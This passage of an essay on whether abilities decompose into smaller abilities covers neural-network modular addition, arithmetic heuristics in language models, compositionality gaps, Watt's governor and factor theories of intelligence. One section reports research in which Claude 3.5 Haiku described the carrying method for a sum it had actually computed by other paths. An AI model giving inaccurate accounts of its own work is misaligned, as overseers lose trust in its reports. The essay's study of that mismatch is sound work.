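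The pizza procedure starts with the same positions on the face but averages them instead of multiplying them. The average is the midpoint of a straight line drawn from 10 to 3, which is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at 15 degrees. Other pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is also at 15 degrees but close to the edge, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 is on the far side of the centre, at 195 degrees.

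Each of the 12 answers has its own line, so one can cut the face into 24 slices and assign two opposite slices to each answer. To find the answer, the network in effect doubles the angle of the midpoint. Doubling 15 degrees gives 30, and doubling 195 degrees gives 390, which is a full turn plus 30. Both ends of the line therefore lead to the number at 30 degrees, which is 1.

A network can double an angle without multiplying its two inputs together. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| roughly equals cos 2*t*, and a network can compute absolute values with very simple parts. The approximation is crude (at 15 degrees it gives 0.71 instead of 0.87), and the trained networks used more elaborate combinations of the same kind.

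Unlike the clock procedure, the pizza procedure can't distinguish between sums of numbers on opposite sides of the face, because the midpoint of each pair is the centre. For example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. The pizza procedure's scores also shrink as the two numbers get closer to being opposite. The score for the right answer is 0.97 for 0 + 1, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and zero for 1 + 7, whereas in the clock procedure it is always 1.

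No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs come close. The networks compensated for this by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each, so that a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle was usually not on another. When the researchers left a pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with three more that complemented the first three it got 100%.

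Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two procedures partly by this weakness. The score for the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were in one network, but not in the other. After they isolated a single circle in the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

Whether these networks are behaviourally equivalent depends on what counts as the output. A perfectly accurate clock network and a perfectly accurate pizza network give the same answer to every problem, but a tester who sees the score for each of the 59 possible answers can tell them apart without looking inside them.

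The procedure a network learned depended on its design. Many modern networks use "attention", which lets them vary how much weight they give to each part of the input. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that ranged from fixed weights to ordinary attention. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza procedure, while those with more mostly learned the clock, probably because attention makes it easier to multiply inputs. The change was fairly sharp, but some networks near the boundary seemed to use the clock procedure on some circles and the pizza procedure on others.

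There were other possibilities. Only 34% of single-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions. These networks also reached perfect accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how they add.

### How many procedures are there?

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

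The exact theorem lets one split a sum modulo 12 into two easier sums, because 12 is 3 × 4. To add 10 and 3, one first divides each number by 3. The remainders are 1 and 0, so the answer must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Dividing by 4 gives remainders of 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the answer must also leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, the first condition allows 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the second allows 1, 5 and 9, so the answer is 1, the only number that satisfies both.

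This can't work for 59, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks do something similar with looser groups. Each neuron responds when the right answer is in a certain group of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. A wrong answer may share a group with the right one on one circle, but it is unlikely to do so on all of them. When the network adds up the contributions of all its neurons, the right answer gets the highest total.

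The evidence covers many more networks than the original clock and pizza. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of different designs, with one to four layers. When they replaced the neurons in the first layer with idealised waves of the kind their theory predicts, the networks in most cases remained just as accurate. The theory also predicts that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed that pattern. The later layers of some networks didn't fit the simplest version of the theory and needed more complicated waves.

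None of this refutes Zhong and colleagues, since the clock still multiplies and the pizza still averages. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network such as a road map by visiting every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. Two programmers may store the list of places to visit in different ways, so their programs differ a good deal when the machine runs them, but both would say they had used breadth-first search.

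One can also describe the procedure in more detail than Zhong and colleagues did. They ran a certain layer on every possible input and established that it doubles the angle, which shows what the layer computes but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the layer as doing this by numerical integration, which means approximating an area by adding up many small pieces. "Double the angle", like "6 and 9 make 15" in the column method, is itself a result that a system could reach in more than one way.

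Whether a clock network and a pizza network use the same procedure depends on how finely one describes procedures. If every method that gives the right answer counts as "adding", all successful systems use the same procedure, but if any difference in the strength of one connection counts, hardly any two networks do. Siegler's results depend on the same choice. By his classification, a child who counted out both numbers on Monday and used the min strategy on Tuesday changed her procedure, but someone who classed both as "counting" would say that she hadn't.

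Once we choose a level of description, which procedure the child or the network used is a question of fact, not wording. Some differences remain at almost any level we could reasonably choose. For example, it would be hard to find a useful description on which remembering that 5 and 4 make 9 is the same as counting up to 9.

The best level of description depends on the question. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because only the pizza has trouble with numbers that sit opposite each other on a circle. That difference doesn't matter for working out how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus.

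### How language models add

The networks in these experiments learned only modular addition, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from text, along with everything else. It might have memorised a huge number of sums, or it might have learned a general method such as the one children learn at school.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neither. They studied four language models, including two sizes of Llama 3, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find the important components, they ran a model on one problem and replaced a single component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the model less likely to give the right answer, the component was important. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, only about 1.5% of the neurons were needed.

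Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. The answer 158 to 226 − 68 came from the combined effect of many neurons, each of which slightly raised the scores of a set of numbers that included 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", where a heuristic is a rough rule. They could classify 91% of the important neurons this way.

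They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems the heuristic applied to, which had averaged 95%, dropped by 29%. It dropped less on other problems. The drop was only partial because each problem depends on several heuristics, and the remaining ones could often still produce the right answer. In one of the models, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

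The problems that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, so a lack of heuristics doesn't seem to explain its errors. But the neurons for the problems it got wrong gave less total support to the right answer, partly because a heuristic doesn't always apply when it should. For example, a neuron for "the first number is even" may respond to most even numbers but not to 226.

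Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with an algorithm, but the heuristics still form a procedure because the model reaches its answer through a definite series of computations. In broad outline, this procedure even resembles the method that McCracken and colleagues found. In both, many neurons each add support to a group of answers, and the right answer gets the most support. The important difference is reliability. The groups in the small networks fit together so well that the right answer always gets the most support, whereas the language model's rough rules have gaps.

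This study supports only limited conclusions. The researchers chose the categories of heuristic, and people may impose categories that make sense to them but do not match how the model works. The models also process any number up to a certain size as a single unit, so 226 is not split into digits. A child can use the column method because she can see the separate digits, so a model that processes numbers digit by digit might add quite differently from the models in this study.

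Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works out 36 + 59, the sum that the three pupils had to do. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. It responds to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and arrives at something near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model then combines the two to get 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

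Pupils also memorise the fact about 6 and 9 that the model has stored, but the model doesn't otherwise follow the column method, because it doesn't carry a 1 from one column to the next. The researchers found that the model also uses this stored fact in text that isn't about sums. When the model was about to write the year of volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, the part for "6 plus 9" helped it to write 1995. When the researchers replaced that part with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998.

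They also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the column method, including the carried 1. That method is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but when the researchers examined how the model had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

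Siegler's children gave reports that matched an independent measure, the time they took, but the model's report conflicted with the evidence from inside it. That evidence is incomplete. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, so the model might do something like carrying in a part the researchers didn't see. Still, they found no sign of it, and the model's description left out both of the paths they did find.

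Siegler's children used different procedures on different occasions, but a language model may combine several on one occasion, so there is no simple account of how it got its answer. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that this is normal for language models. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but together they reach one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to a model's output. Several different combinations may each be enough for a task, with none of them indispensable.

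The experiments on language models described here used systems from 2024 or earlier, and their details may not hold for later ones. Researchers are still studying how general the mechanisms are. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons compute a sum when it is written in symbols, words or computer code. Queloz and Beckmann report that Feucht and colleagues found a group of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses both for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours.

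Many newer models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. If such a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and then uses what it has written, it follows the column method, at least in its written steps. But it still has to produce the 15, and it may do so by estimating the size of the answer on one path and finding the last digit on another.

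## Must an ability be made up of smaller abilities?

The pupil who added 36 and 59 in columns had to do several simpler things, such as carrying the 1. The pupil who counted on from 59 can also add, but she didn't carry anything. This suggests that being able to add is not the same as being able to do those simpler things together.

A decomposition explains an ability as the joint work of smaller abilities. Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) gave philosophers their standard description of how such explanations work. We explain what a system can do by finding simpler capacities and showing that exercising them in a particular organisation amounts to exercising the whole capacity. A car assembly line, for instance, builds a car by having one worker fit the wheels, another fit the windows, and so on. The organisation matters as much as the workers, because painting the car after the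 windows are fitted could leave paint on the glass.

Cummins also used decomposition to define a part's function, or job. *Dispositionalism and dysfunction* quotes his definition, which says that a part has a job only relative to an account of what the whole system can do. The heart's job is to pump in an account of how blood carries oxygen round the body, but to thump in an account of how a chest makes the sounds that a doctor listens for. The parts and jobs we find therefore depend partly on which ability we set out to explain.

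Some decompositions explain very little. One could say that a pupil can do a page of sums because she can do the top half and the bottom half. Cummins thought that a decomposition explains more if the smaller capacities are much simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, and if the way they are organised accounts for more of the whole capacity. In *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull*, he contrasted decomposition with explanation by laws, which he argued is suited to changes of state but not to capacities. A law of fatigue might explain why a pupil slowed down after an hour, but not how she can add.

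### Two ways to give change

A shop assistant takes a £20 note for goods that cost £13.65 and hands back the right change. She may have subtracted 13.65 from 20, got 6.35, and counted out that amount. If so, her ability to give change combines two smaller abilities, subtracting and counting out a given sum of money.

She may instead have counted up from the price. She puts down 5p and says "13.70", then 10p ("13.80"), 20p ("14"), a pound ("15") and a £5 note ("20"). The customer again gets £6.35, but nobody has worked out that figure. The smaller abilities are now recognising coins, counting upwards and stopping at 20.

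Both decompositions fit the ability to give the right change, and each is true of some assistants, but only one includes subtraction. The assistant who counts up may have been hopeless at subtraction at school. She can now find 20 − 13.65 by adding up the money she has put down, so her ability to subtract comes from her ability to give change.

### Keeping a steam engine at a constant speed

Both assistants still work in steps. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used an example from the age of steam to challenge the idea that every ability must consist of steps.

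A steam engine speeds up when the fire burns hotter and slows down when it has to drive another machine, so a mill owner who wants a steady speed needs a governor. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell defined a governor as a part of a machine that keeps the machine's velocity "nearly uniform" despite changes in the driving power or the resistance. This definition specifies what the part must achieve but not how.

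Van Gelder first describes a governor that a programmer might design. It measures the speed of the flywheel, the heavy wheel that the engine turns, and compares it with the desired speed. If the two match, it measures the speed again. If they don't, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and then how far to move the valve that lets in the steam, moves the valve, and starts again. Each step is a smaller task, and a different worker could do each one.

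James Watt's eighteenth-century governor keeps a steam engine's speed steady without a program. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, closing it as they rise and opening it as they fall. If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise, less steam gets in, and the engine slows down.

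An equation for the angle of the arms shows how this works:

acceleration of θ = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* × (rate of change of θ)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, *n* is the number of turns the spindle makes for each turn of the engine, *g* is the strength of gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* stands for friction. The spinning throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction stops them from swinging for ever. At a steady speed, the arms settle where the spinning and gravity balance, at cos θ = *g* / (*l*(*n*ω)²). Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, and at about 45 degrees when it makes 65.

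A second equation would give the change in the engine's speed, which depends on the valve and therefore on the angle θ. Van Gelder concluded that one can't divide the process into steps such as measuring, comparing and calculating, because the speed and the angle are always changing each other at the same time.

The two governors behave slightly differently. Under a heavier load, the engine needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. For that, the arms must hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs a little slower than before. The programmed governor could keep correcting until the old speed returned. But both keep the speed nearly uniform, so by Maxwell's definition both can govern an engine.

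### Does Watt's governor have parts after all?

The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, objects that the angle of the arms does represent the speed of the engine. He thinks that, beyond a correlation between the two, something must use the angle as a stand-in for the speed, and the valve does. Watt added the arms because a flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, but the angle of an arm can.

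Van Gelder had replied in advance that the arms lag behind the engine, so their angle matches the speed only when the speed is steady. This isn't a strong reply, because a thermometer also takes a minute to catch up with a fever, and we still say that it measures temperature. Bechtel points out that anyone who believes in representations has to allow for inaccurate ones. Van Gelder's deeper reason was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle to be described as representation. But it is hard to see why affecting the speed should stop the angle from representing it.

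Watt's governor also has working parts, each with a different job. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) lists the flywheel, the spindle with its arms, and the linkage with its valve. Anyone explaining the device would say what each part is for. An explanation that uses the mathematics of continuous change can therefore still describe a mechanism. Zednik (2011) reached a similar conclusion about some explanations in cognitive science that use this mathematics.

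So van Gelder's contrast was too sharp. If we accept Bechtel's argument, the arms measure the speed and the linkage adjusts the valve, which correspond roughly to two of the programmer's steps. The other steps are harder to find, since no part measures the steam pressure or calculates a change in it. No part compares the actual speed with the desired speed either, because nothing in the device stands for the desired speed alone. The speed the engine settles at depends on the length of the arms, the linkage, the valve, the fire and the load together.

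Bechtel himself says that the tasks of the parts in Watt's governor don't match the programmed governor's operations one to one. He concludes that we should find out what a system's parts do rather than assume they perform the steps we would have expected. Even if all his objections to van Gelder are right, we can't infer from an engine's steady speed that some part of it compares two speeds.

### Three claims about parts

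The statement that an ability has parts can mean at least three things: that every exercise of the ability has some mechanism behind it, that every exercise can be analysed into smaller abilities, or that the same smaller abilities serve every exercise and every agent. The example of the steady engine supports only the first. We can tell without opening the engine house that something physical must be keeping the speed steady. Even this depends on assuming that results have physical causes and that a run of good results wasn't luck.

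An ability need not be made up of smaller abilities. If every ability had to be, the smaller ones would need still smaller ones, without end. At some point the explanation has to describe a mechanism instead of more abilities. We can say that an arm on Watt's governor has the ability to rise when the spindle speeds up, but it rises because of the balance of forces, not because two lesser abilities combine.

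One can always invent parts of an ability, such as doing the first half of a task and then the second half, but a correct result doesn't guarantee that there is a decomposition that explains something. Smaller abilities also needn't belong to separate pieces of the system. The assistant who gives change by counting up uses her abilities to count and to recognise coins, but both are abilities of the whole person. In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues that an analysis of Cummins's kind can be a good explanation even if its elements don't match the system's components.

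The claim that everyone uses the same smaller abilities goes much further. Everyone who arrives in Edinburgh came by some route, but they needn't all have come by the same one. In the same way, every correct answer may come from a sequence of simpler operations, even if no single operation appears in every sequence. The operations can differ even when one child does the same sum twice, as with Siegler's children, who counted on one day and remembered the answer on another.

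Some results include smaller results. A pianist who can play a whole sonata can play its first movement, because the movement is part of the sonata. A success condition can also require certain steps, as in "can add using the column method". In these cases the larger ability implies the smaller ones, but only because its description already includes them. The description "can keep an engine at a steady speed" doesn't include comparing speeds, so it doesn't imply an ability to compare them.

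### Knowing each step but not the answer

Language models provide many examples of the smaller abilities without the larger one. To answer "What is the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set?", one can first work out that the country is Denmark and then recall that its capital is Copenhagen. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-step questions like this one. The models often answered the question for each step correctly but got the combined question wrong, which the researchers called the "compositionality gap". Larger models answered more of the single-step questions correctly, but the gap didn't shrink. It did narrow when the models wrote out the intermediate steps.

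*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the gap in newer models and on a wider range of tasks. One task is to add 100 to a number and double the result. A model shows the gap if it can turn 7 into 107, and 107 into 214, but can't turn 7 into 214 when asked for the final number.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on its own set of 20 two-step questions. The models got 19 or 20 of the 20 single questions right at each step, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first wording. A typical mistake was to give the answer to the first step. These models have between one and two billion connections, which is tiny for 2026, so the gap may be quite different in the largest models. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18% of combined questions even when they had answered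 both simple questions correctly.

The gap between knowing the separate facts and combining them can be much wider. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes an experiment with 100,000 individuals and questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For held-out individuals, the model could name the friend and give the friend's birthday, but it almost always failed to combine the two facts.

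This can happen because a language model passes a question through a series of layers, one after another. If it works out "Denmark" only in a late layer, the question may already have passed the layers that could have supplied the capital. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports earlier studies in which the model had often retrieved the middle fact but its higher layers didn't use it. In 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues copied the internal state from a late layer back into an earlier one, which in effect gave the model a second attempt. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy led to the right answer. The researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question, so no single pair would work that often. Still, where a copy worked, the model had the smaller abilities but lacked the organisation that Cummins's account also requires.

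Some of the gap may come from unreliable access to the facts rather than a failure to combine them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may answer a simple question correctly once without having reliable access to the fact, so its test first checks that the model gives the same answer when the wording changes. Some failures remained after this check. Training a model on chains of one length removed most of them at that length, but helped only weakly with chains slightly longer or shorter. This suggests that combining facts, like adding, may not be a single ability.

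### Getting the answer without a step

The compositionality gap shows that having the smaller abilities isn't enough to have the larger one. Finding out whether they are necessary requires looking for cases where a system gets the whole task right but a supposed part of it wrong.

In 2021, Yixuan Tang, Hwee Tou Ng and Anthony Tung tested question-answering systems that found their answers in passages of text. They took questions that required two steps and wrote out each step as a separate question. The systems failed a large share of the separate questions even when they had answered the combined question correctly.

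A system can answer a question that seems to need two steps by taking a shortcut. One of the 20 questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* leads from the Eiffel Tower to France, and from France to its capital, Paris. But the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and people often mention the two together. A model could answer "Paris" from that association without using the fact that the tower is in France or that Paris is the capital. Sohee Yang and colleagues have since built a set of questions meant to exclude such shortcuts.

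Failures on the separate questions can also mislead. A system may have the information but fail because of the wording, just as a person who can recite the alphabet may hesitate when asked which letter comes before M. She can work it out by reciting from the start, so for her the supposed smaller ability depends on the larger one, as subtraction did for the shop assistant.

These cases matter most when someone concludes that a system lacks an ability because it fails at one part of it. For example, an assessor who concludes that a model can't carry out a dangerous task because it fails one component is assuming that every way of doing the task uses that component.

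### Why decomposition often works

Scientists have had much success by looking for parts, which may seem surprising if outcomes show so little about them. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, gave a general reason for this success in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), with a story about two watchmakers named Tempus and Hora.

Each watch has 1,000 parts. Suppose that each time a watchmaker fits a part, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the telephone rings and whatever he is working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he has to fit about 2.3 million parts, on average, before one watch is finished. Hora first builds groups of ten parts that hold together by themselves, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and finally joins ten of those into a watch. An interruption costs him only the group in his hands, and he needs about 1,200 steps. That makes him nearly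 2,000 times faster. (Simon's own, rougher estimate was 4,000.)

Simon concluded that complex systems that evolve are likely to consist of stable smaller units. He called such systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within each unit and weak, though not negligible, between units. In one of his examples, a building has thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Uneven temperatures soon even out within each room but take much longer to even out across the building, so over a few minutes one can study a room without considering the others.

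This is a good reason to look for parts in animals and in machines that engineers assemble. It applies less clearly to a neural network, because training adjusts all of its connections slightly at each stage, and an interruption doesn't destroy the work already done. But networks can divide up their work. Bechtel describes a 1991 experiment in which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto built a program from three small networks and a fourth that chose between them. The program had to report either which letter it was shown or where the letter was. During training, it came to use one network for identity and another, simpler one for location, although nobody had assigned them these tasks.

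In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Robert Richardson study how biologists find parts in practice. They distinguish decomposition, the assumption that an overall activity results from smaller tasks, from localisation, the assumption that particular components perform those tasks. Bechtel calls both assumptions heuristics because they may turn out to be false. Scientists proceed as if they were true and then look for independent evidence.

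Research on fermentation provides an example of that evidence. Biochemists proposed that cells turn sugar into alcohol through a chain of simpler reactions. They could not test this from the alcohol alone, so they looked for the substances that the chain would produce along the way, and found traces of them in normal cells. When they blocked the enzyme for one of the reactions, the substance it normally consumes accumulated.

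Researchers often start with a decomposition that is too simple. In 1861, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain. In 1874, Carl Wernicke assigned several language tasks to different areas. Later researchers found that such areas also send signals back to one another. Bechtel and Richardson call systems with this kind of feedback "integrated". Such a system can still be decomposed as long as one can say what each part contributes. Bechtel cites a model of the macaque's visual system with 32 areas and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of the possible number. The areas constantly influence each other, but some still deal mainly with colour, others with shape and others with movement.

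### Ten abilities in a language model

*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) applies this way of thinking to the tests researchers use to compare language models. It examines which smaller abilities a model uses when it does well on a test labelled "mathematics" or "common sense".

The researchers chose ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning and recall of facts. For each ability, another language model wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then estimated how much each of the main model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, mattered for answering those questions. They did this by multiplying each weight by how sharply the model's error changes when that weight changes slightly. They set the 1.024% of weights with the highest estimates to zero and ran the damaged model on ten well-known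 tests. They left alone the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another, because damage there made the model produce gibberish.

The result for each ability and test is an "ability impact score":

(score before damage − score after damage) / (score before damage − score from guessing)

A score of 1 means that the damage reduced the model to guessing, and a score of 0 means that it made no difference.

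Llama-3.1-8B got 77.3% right on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, and 74.2% right after the researchers zeroed its weights for quantitative reasoning. They list an impact score of 0.06, although those percentages give 0.04. The effect is small on either figure. Five other abilities had a larger impact, and factual recall had the largest. Spatial reasoning had the same impact as quantitative reasoning.

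This could mean that the model solves mathematics problems almost as well without quantitative reasoning, a supposed part of that ability. Alternatively, the damage may have removed only some of what the model uses for quantitative reasoning, or the model may have several ways of doing the same thing. To decide, we would need to know how badly the damaged model did on the 2,000 quantitative questions.

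One of the damaged models was asked how long a woman walks in five days if she works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes in each of those hours. The correct answer is 200 minutes. The model converted eight hours to 480 minutes, multiplied by five to get 2,400, multiplied by five again, and answered 12,000. Its multiplications were all correct, but it combined the steps wrongly, treating five minutes of walking per hour as five minutes per minute.

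The results on HumanEval, a test of writing computer programs, are better evidence for distinct abilities. Damage to the weights for understanding relationships between people or things had an impact of 0.33, compared with 0.05 for damage to those for deductive reasoning. Both removed the same number of weights, so the amount of damage can't explain the difference. On MBPP, another programming test, all ten impacts were between 0.09 and 0.13. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that programming requires a broad range of skills. It might also mean that any damage of this size harms a model's programming about equally. Zeroing the same number of weights at random could test this.

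They also compared three models and found the profiles broadly consistent, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They use 0.5 as the reference point, but two unrelated profiles could easily score above that because both have to spread their impact over the same ten abilities. The result is therefore weak evidence that different models use the same parts.

The choice of the ten abilities limits all of these findings. Kim and colleagues adapted them from a theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from patterns in people's test scores. The method scores every test on only these ten, so it can't reveal an eleventh. If Llama adds along two parallel paths, as Claude did when adding 36 and 59, its profile has no entry for either path, and damage to them would be recorded under whichever of the ten abilities shared their weights.

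To check the questions, ten reviewers matched a sample of them to the ten abilities, and chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time. This shows that people agree about what each question is supposed to test, but not that the model answers it with a corresponding ability. All 20,000 questions require the model to read English and choose between options, so some of the weights that matter for one ability probably matter for the others.

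Suppose an engineer studied Watt's governor in the same way, starting from the programmer's list of steps. She would find that bending the arms impaired "measuring", "comparing" and "calculating" together. She might report that governing an engine uses a mixture of all three, and she could not tell from her results that she had started with the wrong list.

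## Can patterns in test scores reveal underlying abilities?

The theory behind Kim and colleagues' ten abilities starts from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure this with correlations. The correlation between two tests is 1 if scores on one rise exactly in step with scores on the other, negative if people who do well on one tend to do badly on the other, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. Correlations between mental tests are almost always positive, even when the tests seem to have little in common.

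The same correlations between test scores could come from a single general ability that contributes to every test, from many small abilities that tests share, or from separate abilities that help one another to grow.

### One factor behind the marks

The case for a general ability goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, whose *General Intelligence* (1904) compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in their lessons, in music, and in telling apart two notes of nearly the same pitch. Classics correlated at 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English, 0.70 with mathematics, 0.66 with pitch and 0.63 with music. For each of the other subjects, the correlations with the rest fell in almost the same order. Music correlated more strongly with classics than with pitch (0.40), which is odd if musical talent depends mainly on an ear for pitch.

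Spearman explained this with what psychologists now call a factor, a quantity that nobody measures directly but that would account for the correlations between tests if it existed. A test's loading is the strength of the link between the factor and the scores on that test. With one factor, each person's score is:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The remainder covers luck and anything specific to that test. If the remainders on different tests are unrelated, and all scores are on a common scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.6 and 0.8 correlate at 0.48.

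This gives a way to check for a single factor. If there is one, then for any four tests, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 multiplied by the correlation between tests 3 and 4 equals the product of all four loadings. Pairing the tests differently, such as 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, must give the same result. In Spearman's table, the three ways of pairing classics, French, English and mathematics give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal.

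After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated loadings of 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music. He concluded that the correlations came from "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and the possibility of a group later proved very important.

### Thomson's dice

Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that correlations like these can arise without a general ability. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to imitate ten tests taken by a class of 36 boys. He threw 145 dice for each boy, and the boy's score on each test was the total of certain dice. Each of 109 dice counted towards only one test. The other 36 each counted towards several tests, but never more than five of the ten, so no die could stand for a general ability.

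Two of these tests correlate to the extent that they share dice. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation is 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice in all. He then applied Spearman's checks for a general factor, and the scores passed.

Thomson had arranged the dice by hand and admitted that the arrangement wasn't random, but he argued that Spearman's checks couldn't rule out such an arrangement. He concluded only that the mathematics didn't settle whether general ability was real.

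His later theory didn't need a special arrangement, because each test draws at random on a large stock of small elements, such as pieces of information and habits of thought. For example, a mind might have 10,000 elements. People differ in how strong each element is, but someone who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Test 1 draws on a random 36% of the elements, test 2 on 64%, test 3 on 25% and test 4 on 81%. Everyone uses the same elements for the same test, and a person's score is the total strength of those elements.

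Test 1 uses 3,600 elements and test 2 uses 6,400. Because the draws are random, about 36% of the elements in test 2 are also in test 1, which makes 2,304. The formula for the dice gives a correlation of 2,304/√(3,600 × 6,400) = 0.48. The size of the stock cancels out, so if the two tests draw on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, their expected correlation is:

*r*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ / √(*p*₁*p*₂) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

In the same way, tests 3 and 4 correlate at 0.45, tests 1 and 3 at 0.30, and tests 2 and 4 at 0.72. The remaining pairs correlate at 0.54 and 0.40. In Spearman's check, 0.48 × 0.45, 0.30 × 0.72, and 0.54 × 0.40 all equal 0.216.

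A single factor with loadings of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the square roots of the four shares, produces exactly the same six correlations. The people in this example have thousands of unrelated elements rather than one common ability, but someone who saw only the correlations might conclude that all four tests measure a single ability to different degrees.

### Is the difference real?

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson merely restated Spearman's theory. Thomson often said that the laws of chance alone produce the pattern. Tredoux replies that the pattern comes from the share of elements each test draws on, which Thomson assumed. He also argues that an element able to help with any test is already a small piece of general ability.

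He is right about chance, since the shares play the same role in Thomson's model as the loadings do in Spearman's. But his second point concedes a lot, because if general ability is just the whole stock of elements, it isn't a part of the mind with its own function. *Measuring mental capacity* finds the two models statistically indistinguishable but "radically different" as accounts of how the brain works.

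Other evidence may count against Thomson's theory. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports three problems raised by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Third, brain damage sometimes has very specific effects, whereas Thomson's theory seems to predict general ones.

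Spearman's own results illustrate the problem of narrow tests. He estimated a loading of 0.94 for telling two notes apart, which he described as a single monotonous act. On Thomson's model, the boys he tested would have to use about 88% of their elements to do this. That is hard to believe, although Spearman tested few boys and his correction for errors had raised the loading.

Thomson's theory also has some support. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that nobody seems able to make a test that measures only one thing, so some overlap between tests is inevitable. If Thomson was right, scores on tests that shared no elements would not be correlated.

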